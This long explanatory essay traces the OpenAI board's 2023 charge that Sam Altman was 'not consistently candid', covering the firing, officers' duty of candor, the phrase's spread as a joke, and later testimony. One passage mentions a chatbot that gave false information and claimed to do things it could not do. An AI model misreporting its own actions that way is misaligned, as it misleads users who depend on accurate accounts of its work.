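# "Not consistently candid": the OpenAI board's phrase about Sam Altman and what became of it

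## What the board said, and what it left out

The board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, removed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) wrote that his departure followed "a deliberative review process by the board", in which the directors concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board ...". They added that they no longer had confidence in his ability to lead the company. The announcement gave no further explanation. Within five days Altman had his job back, and "not consistently candid" was becoming a joke.

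Altman was 38 and had previously run the startup incubator Y Combinator. In 2015 he helped start OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory, with the mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) benefits everyone. ChatGPT made him famous. On a world tour in 2023, as O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, reported, fans mobbed him in London. By then the laboratory had long since outgrown what a charity could raise. In March 2019 it had set up a company beneath itself, OpenAI LP, whose investors could earn a capped return, at most 100 times their money in the first round, with any excess going to the charity. The charity's directors, the nonprofit board, controlled this company, and OpenAI (2019) had every investor and employee sign that its charter came ahead of their financial stake. The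 campaign Not For Private Gain quotes a later operating agreement in which the mission takes "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Microsoft put in billions on these terms and, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* notes, got no seat on the nonprofit board. (OpenAI has since changed the arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the charity is now the OpenAI Foundation, and since October 2025 it has controlled a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap.)

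Dismissing the chief executive was the strongest action the directors could take. Altman held no equity, so a board vote was enough to remove him. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023), published on the day of the firing, contrasted this with Meta, which cannot fire Mark Zuckerberg. Altman had presented the board's power over him as a safeguard. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June 2023, in an interview that Guest and Meaker (2023) recalled two weeks after the firing in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*. The board had six members at the time, so four votes made a majority. Altman and Greg Brockman, the chairman and president, held two of the seats. The other four members were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site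 Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of a Georgetown University research center.

### The sentence, piece by piece

The directors told the public that they had followed a "deliberative review process", meaning that they had taken their time and weighed something. Later evidence supports the claim that they took their time. The New Yorker's investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), describes weeks of furtive discussions among them that autumn. Sutskever testified in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

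"Review" is more doubtful. It suggests an inquiry in which the person under review gets to answer, and nothing in the announcement indicates that Altman did. O'Brien reported Brockman's account that Altman joined a video call at noon that Friday and Sutskever told him he was being fired. Altman testified at the same trial that the directors would tell him only that he hadn't been consistently candid, and refused to explain why (Lopatto 2026, live coverage for The Verge). He was defending a lawsuit when he said this, but his account is consistent with how little the directors told anyone else.

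"Candid" is a wider word than "truthful". A candid person not only avoids saying anything false but also tells people what they need to know, even if they don't ask, so an omission can breach candor without any lie. Company lawyers use the word in much this sense. The legal scholar Dibadj, writing about what directors owe shareholders, treats "duty of candor" and "duty of disclosure" as two names for one duty. When Toner spelled out the charge in May 2024, she listed "withholding information", misrepresentation and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). All of these fit under "not candid", so people reading the announcement in November 2023 couldn't tell which of these the directors meant.

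In a hypothetical case, a charity owns a company that makes infusion pumps for hospitals, and a director asks the chief executive whether the new model passed its safety tests. He answers, truthfully, that it passed all twelve in March. He doesn't mention that the pump failed a thirteenth test, which the engineers devised in April, or that two hospitals are already using the pump. The directors approve a wider launch. They had no reason to ask about a test they had never heard of, but he knew what they were trying to find out and let them go on believing that the pump had passed every test.

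If that happens once, it may be an oversight. If it happens again over a supplier and again over a resignation, the directors can no longer rely on any answer he gives, even a complete one. That is roughly what "consistently" implies. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* cites a person familiar with the board's thinking, who said that no single incident had set off the firing, only a growing sense among most of the directors that they couldn't trust Altman to be fully candid. Toner later said much the same under oath, describing a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty and candor" in testimony quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*.

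Taken literally, though, "not consistently candid" implies that Altman was candid some of the time, and it would be true of nearly everyone. The adverb also makes the charge awkward to test, because his accusers would have to produce several episodes to establish a pattern, and Altman could not refute it by explaining only one.

The directors limited the accusation to what Altman told the board. They did not accuse him of misleading users, investors, staff or governments. That limit was lost almost immediately. Michigan Public's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI fires CEO Sam Altman for lack of candor with company* (2023), published the same evening, widened the accusation in its headline to the whole company.

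The directors said they fired Altman because his lack of candor hindered them in their "responsibilities". Their job was to hold the company to its mission, and three of the four did not work there. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley testified in 2026 about growing doubts whether the nonprofit board exercised meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to get much higher. Directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them may still hold all their formal powers, but they don't know when to use them.

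### What a chief executive owes a board

This is an old problem in corporate law. Outside directors depend on the company's officers for information, much of which comes in a package the officers prepare before each meeting. O'Hare (2019), in *Private Ordering and Improving Information Flow to the Board of Directors*, observed that after a scandal, investors ask where the board was and the board replies that it didn't know. Yet O'Hare found it surprisingly unclear whether officers had to tell directors anything. The corporation statute of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, contains no such duty, and the few court cases left the question open. O'Hare proposed a bylaw requiring the chief executive and the chief financial officer to promptly give the board whatever information it needs to do its job.

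The standard example is Disney, whose chief executive, Michael Eisner, hired a friend as president and later fired him at great expense. According to *Senior Corporate Officers and the Duty of Candor* (Barclift, 2006), the Delaware court found that Eisner had failed to keep the board informed and had pressured it to approve his decisions, but held that he had breached no fiduciary duty. The parties had treated officers and directors as owing the same duties, so the court did not decide what Eisner owed the board as chief executive. Barclift argued that a senior officer who knows something important that the directors don't should have an affirmative duty to tell them.

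In January 2023, ten months before OpenAI's board acted, a Delaware judge came close to that position. Laster (2023) held in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that corporate officers owe a duty of oversight, which includes gathering information and reporting it upward. The reasoning drew partly on agency law, which requires agents to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts they know or should know, without being asked, if the principal would want them or the facts are material to the agent's work. The pump maker's chief executive fails that test even if everything he said was accurate.

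The board could dismiss Altman without showing that he was liable for damages. Laster kept the bar for liability high, requiring bad faith for a failure of oversight and, following an earlier case, gross negligence or disloyalty for a failure to share information. But he also wrote that an officer who told the directors he had no obligation to report to them "would not hold that position for long". The ruling doesn't settle what Altman owed his directors, because McDonald's is a business corporation and OpenAI, Inc. is a charity. Its reasoning seems to carry over, though, since it rests on part-time directors' dependence on full-time managers. In their announcement, the directors gave loss of confidence in Altman as their reason, which was enough to dismiss him without alleging a breach of law.

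### What was missing, and how people filled it in

The announcement cited no incident, date or evidence. O'Brien reported that OpenAI declined to answer questions about what the alleged lack of candor concerned. The details emerged only later and in pieces. The charge appears in the body of the press release but not in the directors' quoted statement, which thanks Altman for his "many contributions to the founding and growth of OpenAI" and calls new leadership necessary without giving a reason.

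Readers first noticed how harsh the announcement was. That day, Daring Fireball called it "absolutely scathing" by the standards of corporate boards and noted widespread speculation about a scandal. Axios pointed out that departing executives usually get faint praise, silence, or a line about spending more time with their family. When a board drops these euphemisms, people reasonably suppose that it knows of something serious. Some online commentators argued that "not candid" in such an announcement can only mean that the executive lied about something material. Others replied that it might mean he wasn't forthcoming, or even that the directors were tired of working with him. Although the ordinary meaning of the word allows the milder reading, the directors must have known that the conventions of such announcements favor the harsher one.

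On Saturday, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that "malfeasance" had played no part in the decision, and that it had nothing to do with how the company handled its finances, business, safety, security or privacy. He called it a "breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". The full text is in Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). Lightcap was not a director, and was reporting what management had gathered from several conversations with the board. His memo also acknowledged staff concerns about how the directors had handled things. His account doesn't squarely contradict the board's, because a chief executive can mislead directors about matters Lightcap didn't list, such as the running of the board itself. But his description allowed for the possibility that nobody was at fault, which the board's charge of a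 lack of candor did not.

Another theory was that the phrase concealed a dispute over safety. Fortune (2023) relayed anonymous accounts, first given to Bloomberg, that Altman and Sutskever disagreed about how fast to commercialize AI and how to reduce possible public harm, and that this dispute had come to a head around the company's developer conference earlier that month. Altman has never fully accepted the official reason. "I do have doubts that was the full reason," he testified in 2026, according to the Daily Journal.

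The Lightcap memo counts against this, since it explicitly ruled out safety practices. The person who spoke to Axios also said that no recent leap in AI capability lay behind the decision. But that person said the directors saw the safe development of ever more capable technology as their main job, and felt they couldn't do it if they couldn't trust what Altman told them. On this account the theories are less at odds, because safety was why candor mattered, though the dispute wasn't about safety itself. The account came anonymously from the board's side during the conflict, so it deserves the usual caution.

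### Five days

The directors had named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. He quit the company within hours. Murati held the post from 17 to 19 November and spent that time trying to get Altman and Brockman reinstated, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. On Sunday night, with Altman back in the building to negotiate, the directors turned him down and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. The same day, Microsoft committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

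On Monday Sutskever changed sides. "I never intended to harm OpenAI," he wrote, in a post that Fortune quoted, and he promised to do everything he could to reunite the company. He also signed a staff letter demanding that the board, himself included, resign. The letter had more than 500 signatures when it became public, and by the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees had signed it.

The employees who signed the letter told the directors they were "incapable of overseeing OpenAI", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the company got new independent directors and brought back Altman and Brockman. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* printed the passage in which they wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. It is startling that 97%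 of employees signed, and according to Axios the directors had not expected it. But the letter is weak evidence on whether Altman was candid with the board. Few of the 747 signatories can have known what he told the directors in private, and a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion was also at risk.

Shear lasted until 21 November. Overnight into the 22nd, the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a largely new board: Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chairman; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four directors behind the firing to keep his seat. Altman was formally reinstated on 29 November, as *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* (Metz, 2023) reported that day. Altman's and Taylor's messages to the company, in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on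 the board and promised an independent review of what both men called "recent events". Altman wrote that he bore Sutskever "zero ill will" and thanked Toner and McCauley for their effort, but neither he nor Taylor mentioned candor.

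## How the phrase became a joke and a label

Altman and Taylor avoided the word, but others had already been quoting the board's sentence for days. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023), published on the day of the firing, put "not consistently candid" in the second half of its headline. That afternoon, on the discussion site MetaFilter, Rhaomi (2023), in *A torrid love affair with GPT-5 has not been ruled out*, shortened the charge to "inconsistent candor". Fifteen minutes later someone replied, "Irony is not dead yet." The commenter didn't explain the irony, which may have been that a company named OpenAI had a problem with openness, or that the maker of a chatbot notorious for confident falsehoods was complaining about honesty.

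### Why it was easy to reuse

"Not consistently candid" is a litotes, an understatement that makes its point by denying the opposite. Sutskever used another at a staff meeting on the day of the firing. According to an account that circulated in the MetaFilter thread, someone asked him whether "backroom removals" were a good way to govern the most important company in the world, and he agreed that there was "a not ideal element to it".

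Readers understood the phrase as an accusation of lying. One MetaFilter commenter wrote that the press release "all but called him a liar", and the blog Boing Boing headed its discussion *OpenAI abruptly fires CEO Sam Altman for lying*. The directors had some reason to be careful, since a company that publicly calls a man a liar risks a defamation suit. But the phrase is funny because its wording is so mild for such a serious accusation. The mild wording also makes it useful to people who want to call Altman a liar without using the word, because they can say they are only quoting his board.

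The board's statement also lacked facts. More than three weeks after the firing, The Star's *OpenAI's Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) still described it as "devoid of any details", and people had long since supplied their own, such as the love affair with GPT-5 in Rhaomi's title. Users of Manifold, a prediction betting site, could submit explanations for the firing and bet on them. The leading answers were sensible and cited a disagreement over the company's direction. Further down, Rhaomi found poisoning by LK-99 (a supposed superconductor that had excited people online that summer) and the theory that Altman was the real author of Osama bin Laden's "Letter to America". If the directors had named an incident, people would presumably have joked about that instead.

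The phrase's grammar also makes it easy to reuse. People who quote it usually cut at least the words "with the board", and what remains has no date or object and can take any subject, such as a landlord who is "not consistently candid" about the boiler. The wording is also easy to change. Removing "not" turns the phrase into a boast, and moving the negative onto the adverb gives "inconsistently candid".

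### Who the joke was on

At first the joke was mostly on the board. The day after the firing, Fortune (2023) wrote that the directors had dismissed Altman for an "unexplained sin". Another article from those days, which survives in AIPressRoom's repost, *‘Not consistently candid’*, called the board's wording a "cryptic phrase" in its headline and described the explanation as even more baffling than the firing. A user on Boing Boing's forum applied the wording to OpenAI itself, calling the company "consistently less than candid over the uncandidty [sic] of former CEO".

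That criticism is fair, because the directors had accused Altman of keeping things from them and were now keeping their reasons from everyone else. The parallel isn't exact, since a board has no general duty to explain a personnel decision to the public. But the silence hurt the directors tactically. In May 2024, Fortune (2024) observed that the lack of clear reasons had made Altman look like a man wronged by "a bunch of clumsy amateurs".

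Altman made his own joke that weekend, posting that if he started "going off", the board should go after him for the full value of his shares. The joke was presumably that he didn't have any. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of OpenAI, had sat beside Altman at a Senate hearing in May when a senator asked about Altman's stake in the company and Altman replied, "I have no equity in OpenAI." In early December, Marcus pointed out that Altman had a stake in Y Combinator, which had a stake in OpenAI. He called the answer "only half the truth" and added the hashtag #notconsistentlycandid. OpenAI described the indirect stake as a small investment.

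Marcus wrote when, by his account, nearly everyone had dismissed the board's charge, and he used the phrase to argue that the directors had meant what they said. He also stretched it to cover what Altman told Congress, though "not candid" is a fair description of an accurate answer that leaves something out.

On 22 December 2023, five weeks after the firing, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse launched a podcast on "AI safety, philosophy and other things" and named it *Consistently Candid*, dropping the "not" from the board's phrase. By the following June she had released eleven episodes, with guests who included the founder of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Another guest was Nathan Labenz, who had tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. He reposted their conversation on his own show, The Cognitive Revolution, as *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism,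 from the Consistently Candid podcast*. He called her podcast "brilliantly named" without explaining why, and seems to have assumed that his listeners would recognize the phrase. The title also works for people who don't, because it sounds like a promise from a host who, Labenz said, was fairly new to the subject and asked plain questions. After a long hiatus, Hastings-Woodhouse revived the podcast to interview Steven Adler, who had worked on policy and safety at OpenAI until 2024, about scrutinizing the safety practices of AI companies.

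The altered form, "inconsistently candid", outlasted the hashtag. About six months after the firing, when artists and former employees were questioning whether people could trust OpenAI, Zeff wrote in a Gizmodo item, *Sam Altman’s ‘Inconsistent Candor’ Is Showing*, that the board had indirectly called Altman a liar, "but about what exactly?" In January 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter as TheZvi, used "Inconsistently Candid" as a section heading in *OpenAI #10*. The section discussed a Bloomberg interview in which Altman had to explain, more than a year after the firing, what the board had meant.

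By April 2026 Mowshowitz was using a variant of the phrase in passing, without quotation marks or explanation. In *OpenAI #16* he compared Altman's and Elon Musk's accounts of how they fell out, and began a sentence, "For all the places I think Altman is inconsistently candid". He then said he believed Altman's version of this story. With the altered phrase, a writer can express general distrust of Altman and still believe him about Musk, which would be harder after calling him a liar.

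### A label for Altman

Reporters had a more practical use for the phrase, because they may need to remind readers in half a sentence that Altman's board once fired him. The directors published only one reason, and quoting it is short and safe, so it became a label that reporters attach to him again and again. When The New Yorker published its investigation of Altman in 2026, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* included the usual background, that the board had fired him in 2023, "saying only" that he had not been consistently candid.

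IBTimes UK reported the phrase as something the board said. Boing Boing, in *Sam Altman smiles through another “it’s improving”*, which was online by April 2026, introduced Altman as "once fired for being 'not consistently candid in his communications'". The words "for being" present the accusation as an established fact, although the quotation marks still credit the wording to someone else. Readers who see this version often enough could easily come to believe that somebody had proved the charge.

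The Boing Boing item also comes closest to using the phrase against a machine. It described a chatbot that gave false information and told users it was doing things it could not do, while Altman smiled and called this a "known issue". The author applied the label to Altman and called the chatbot "lying", leaving readers to connect the two. It's a good joke, but the comparison is loose because a language model that makes up an answer usually has no correct answer to hold back, and its errors are not evidence about what Altman told his directors.

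### Other jokes about the same events

The firing prompted many jokes, most of which had nothing to do with candor. The Daily Dot (2023) collected memes about Altman's return, some posted before it happened. One was based on a doctored photograph from which Joseph Stalin's associates vanished, but in the meme Stalin vanished instead. Others used clips from the television series *The Office* and *Entourage* to depict Altman walking back into the building. These memes depended on that week's news, so people had little reason to post them afterward.

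Employees who sided with Altman posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on X, one after another, early on 20 November, the day they threatened to quit. They meant it sincerely, as a warning to the directors that they could be left with a company that had no staff.

A closer rival is "What did Ilya see?" The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had ridiculed people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, posted the question on 23 November 2023, prefaced with "Seriously though". Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever*, recorded that Musk agreed within hours that something must have scared Sutskever into acting. Reuters had reported the same day that OpenAI researchers had warned the board about a possibly dangerous new AI, and that some staff thought a project called Q*, which could reportedly solve basic mathematics problems, might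 be a breakthrough. People who asked what Ilya saw were therefore often imagining a laboratory discovery, and could enjoy the question without having a view about Altman's honesty. It was probably also the better-known joke. The Verge called it "the meme seen 'round the world", or at least round the tech industry, in a passage quoted two years later in Slashdot's *Why Sam Altman Was Booted From OpenAI, According To New Testimony*.

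"Sam this is very bad" dates from the same weekend, but the public learned of it much later. At about half past two on the Monday morning, while the directors were refusing to take Altman back, he texted Murati to ask whether things looked "directionally good or bad", adding that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was anxious. In thevergetoday's (2026) account of the exchange, she answered, "Directionally very bad. Sam this is very bad." The texts became evidence in the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, and CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that Murati's reply had inspired "countless memes". Unlike the board's phrase, it is funny because it is so blunt.

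It is hard to judge how popular the phrase has been compared with other jokes about the firing. The online encyclopedia Know Your Meme quotes the board's words as background in its entry on the firing, but the jokes it collects are mostly about other things, such as the general confusion (a post with over 6,000 likes in three days) and OpenAI's peculiar structure (over 2,000 in less than one). The entry lists search interest as "Unavailable". On MetaFilter, 22 people marked the reply about irony as a favorite, while 29 favorited a comment sharing The Register's headline, "Control Altman delete". Nobody seems to have published a count of how often people have used the phrase, and a simple search would mix the jokes with all the news reports that quote the sentence seriously.

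The people known to have played with the phrase are a fairly narrow group of AI safety writers, critics of Altman, technology journalists and online forum regulars. General news outlets have spread it much more widely, but as a quotation. Although the phrase could be applied to anyone, the documented jokes are all about Altman, OpenAI or its products, apart from the podcast's name.

The story of the firing reached a wider public with Luca Guadagnino's film *Artificial*, which came out in October 2026 with Andrew Garfield as Altman. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, found it despairing and exhilarating, and The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) likened Garfield's Altman to a manipulative Bond villain. It is unconfirmed whether anyone in the film says the board's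 phrase.

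## What has come out about Altman's candor

The directors gave no examples when they fired Altman. Former directors, reporters and witnesses under oath have since supplied dozens, many of them minor, and five come up repeatedly. Altman allegedly told the directors something false in some of these, and left something out or gave different people contradictory accounts in others. The evidence is much better for some than for others.

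### Five incidents

The most famous incident is probably the least damaging. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview, which Hetzner (2024) reported the next day in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Altman hasn't disputed the omission. He replied, as quoted in *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show*, that the November 2022 launch was a low-key research release, that the model behind it had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about a wider release plan. The evaluation also cites a report in The Atlantic that employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, with the highest guess being 100,000. An omission is serious only if the person could tell that the matter was important, and hardly anyone at OpenAI could tell that here. Still,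 directors whose job was to oversee the release of AI might reasonably have expected to hear about even a small public launch.

A more serious omission concerns the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invested in young AI companies. Toner said Altman never told the board that he owned it, although he "constantly" claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Futurism's *Trial by Fire* summarizes how the directors found out, based on an excerpt from a book about Altman by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. According to that summary, a director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that the fund was apparently not paying the investors it was supposed to pay, and it took months more to establish that Altman owned it.

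OpenAI confirms that Altman owned the fund. It said in February 2024 that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to get started, that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and that he had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. He gave up control that April, as Fortune noted. In Hagey's account, which Mowshowitz summarized in *OpenAI #12*, Altman also cited tax reasons. All this may explain why he owned the fund, but not why he didn't tell the directors, who needed to know to judge his independence.

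Whether he also told them something false depends on what he said in private. The evaluation found no public statement by Altman that he had no financial interest in OpenAI, only the narrower claim that he had no equity. He confirmed in court in 2026 that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, Bloomberg Government reported.

The accusation about GPT-4's safety approvals is that Altman made a false statement. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of Hagey's excerpt, he told the board in the winter of 2022 that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later found that the committee had approved only one. She had made this charge more vaguely in her interview, saying that Altman repeatedly gave the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.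 If Hagey's account is right, Altman's statement to the board was false, but he may have believed it. The committee's records would presumably show what it approved. Altman replied to Toner's interview as a whole, saying, "I respectfully, but very significantly disagree with her recollection of events."

Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. According to a passage of The New Yorker's investigation that Mowshowitz quotes, an employee pulled McCauley aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Hagey's account, which Windows Central relayed, agrees on the main points, and Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told The New Yorker on the record that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored". This omission is harder to excuse than the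 one about ChatGPT because a partner had skipped a required safety review, and directors responsible for safety would want to know that however small the test was. The criticism assumes that Altman knew about the test when he briefed them, as both accounts imply.

The dispute over Toner's paper is where "not consistently candid" comes closest to meaning "lied". In October 2023 she and colleagues published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavorably with that of its rival Anthropic. Altman objected that criticism from a director would look bad while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, and he spoke to other directors about removing her. Bloomberg reported in December 2023 that, according to several people, he misrepresented the directors' views to one another in these conversations. One of them said he told some directors that McCauley had said, "Helen's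 obviously got to go." McCauley rejected this. In Hagey's account, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner out.

If he said it, he made a false statement about one director to another, and they found out by comparing notes. But the accounts differ on how blatant it was. A 2023 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in the evaluation, reported only that he "left a misleading perception" of another member's view, which a person can do with a vague remark. He also didn't invent all the opposition to Toner. Sutskever later testified that he himself had supported removing her at one point.

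OpenAI told Bloomberg that this account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection of these conversations". Bloomberg's sources also said that while Altman was negotiating his return, he offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views. The directors worried that an apology for one incident would make that incident look like the only reason for the firing. The offer is the closest thing to an admission in any of the five cases, but the sources are anonymous, and someone trying to get his job back may offer to apologize for things he doesn't believe he did.

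### How the evidence accumulated

In December 2023 almost all the accusers were anonymous. Bloomberg reported that some senior executives had complained to the directors about Altman, and that employees were wary of approaching board members because they feared what would happen if he found out. Altman had also pressed for a statement clearing him of wrongdoing, but the directors refused. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the senior leadership had unanimously asked for him back after the firing.

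The new board announced the outcome of its review of the firing in March 2024. Taylor and Summers had hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board. OpenAI published only a summary (OODA Loop, 2024). According to OpenAI, WilmerHale found that the firing was caused by "a breakdown in trust" between the old board and Altman rather than by concerns about product safety, the pace of development, finances, or statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' announcement "accurately recounted" their decision and rationales, and that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

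This gives little support to either Altman's critics or his defenders. WilmerHale confirmed that the directors had given their real reason, but not that they were right about him. And a chief executive can mislead his board without doing anything that requires it to dismiss him. OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether Altman misled the board.

WilmerHale was more definite about procedure, finding that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. This confirms that the directors' "review" was limited, although WilmerHale considered their announcement accurate.

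After the review the board expressed full confidence in Altman, and Taylor called its conclusion unanimous. That would include D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier. Perhaps he found the case weaker on inspection, or thought the company couldn't survive a second firing. But in a joint statement quoted in Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024), Toner and McCauley repeated what they had told the investigators, that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable."

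In the May interview, Toner put her name to accusations that had mostly been anonymous and explained why the directors had taken so long to act. Whenever they raised an episode, Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", and after years of this all four of them decided that they couldn't believe what he told them. An explanation that sounds innocent may be true, and Toner had reason to resent Altman, who had tried to push her off the board. According to the evaluation, the evidence then public suggested, if anything, that Altman had not made an egregious attempt to mislead the directors. Toner was then the only named person who said he had lied to the board in order to remove her.

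Hagey's excerpt, which The Wall Street Journal ran in March 2025, added the details about GPT-4 and showed how much of the directors' information had come from Murati. That October, lawyers in Musk's lawsuit questioned Sutskever under oath. The partial *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* describes in detail how the case against Altman developed.

Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives, and of pitting them against one another. The three outside directors had discussed the subject with him and then asked for supporting screenshots. He sent the memo only to those directors, as a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman knew about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

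Reports differ on the length of the Sutskever memos. The memo in the deposition is 52 pages long and is about Altman; Sutskever wrote a separate one about Brockman. According to Mowshowitz, The New Yorker reported 70 pages of Slack messages about both men, so the two figures probably describe different sets of documents.

The questioning showed how little Sutskever had checked. He got most or all of his screenshots from Murati. He wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior, which he had heard from Murati, who had heard it from Lightcap. He never asked Lightcap about it. In another section he accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, needed to go through the safety committee. According to Hagey, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said it didn't, and Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, denied saying so. Sutskever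 had not spoken to Kwon and didn't know whether the model had gone through the committee. Asked why he hadn't talked to the people named in the memo, he said, "It didn't occur to me." He called the process that led to the firing "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

So accusations that seem to come from several people may all go back to Murati. But Sutskever said he had since learned no facts that changed his view, and he had experienced at least one episode himself. He testified that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". Because Sutskever was a director, that falls within the board's charge in a way that misleading Murati does not.

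His motives are mixed. He had been waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". But he still owned a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value, and he believed the company was probably paying his legal fees, so he had little to gain financially by discrediting its chief executive.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published The New Yorker's investigation in April 2026. It runs to 16,000 words, according to Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), in *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, and draws on interviews with more than a hundred people. The reporters also used notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". They found no "smoking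 gun". Taken singly, they wrote, many of the episodes might get a shrug, such as Altman offering the same job to two people. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that most of their sources felt they couldn't rely on "any baseline of truth" from Altman, even on trivial subjects. One story had him claiming to be a champion ping-pong player and then turning out to be among the worst in the office. (Altman said it was probably a joke.)

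A less trivial allegation comes from Amodei, who now runs a competitor to OpenAI. He says he found a clause in a contract with Microsoft that let Microsoft block OpenAI from mergers, and that Altman denied the clause existed even though Amodei read it aloud to him. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

It is hard to know how much weight a collection of incidents like this deserves. Anyone who runs a company for years will tell some people conflicting things, and a colleague who recorded only those occasions could fill a long memo. But Amodei and Sutskever, who according to The New Yorker were never close friends, reached similar conclusions about Altman, which makes selective record-keeping a less convincing explanation.

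The reporters also raised doubts about the WilmerHale review. According to Mowshowitz's summary, they described an inquiry limited to narrow questions of possible criminality, but OpenAI had said the lawyers evaluated management and governance issues. Altman told the reporters he believed every director who joined after his reinstatement had received an oral briefing on the review. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie".

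Altman's own account has changed in emphasis over the years. In an essay that TheZvi quoted in January 2025, he called the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". The New Yorker reported that on a tense call after the firing, when the directors pressed him to acknowledge a pattern of deception, he said, "I can't change my personality." He doesn't recall saying it. A few days after the article appeared, and hours after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house, he published a blog post, which Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* discusses. He admitted in the post to mistakes that included avoiding conflict during the board dispute, according to AI Directory. Avoiding conflict is a lesser fault than lying, but the two can look alike, since one way to avoid a conflict is to tell each person what they want to hear. Farrow, who rejected the more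 sinister portraits of Altman, thought he was now reckoning with the consequences of being a people pleaser.

### Musk v. Altman

The trial began in Oakland at the end of April 2026. Musk alleged that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's charitable mission for profit, so the jury did not have to decide why the board had fired Altman. But Musk's lawyers wanted jurors to distrust Altman, so they used testimony from people who had worked with him.

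Toner testified by video that the pattern of behavior that led to the firing concerned Altman's honesty and candor as well as "his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Murati, also on video, said that he had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Her testimony matters because so much of the Sutskever memo depends on her, and she was now supporting at least the general charge under oath.

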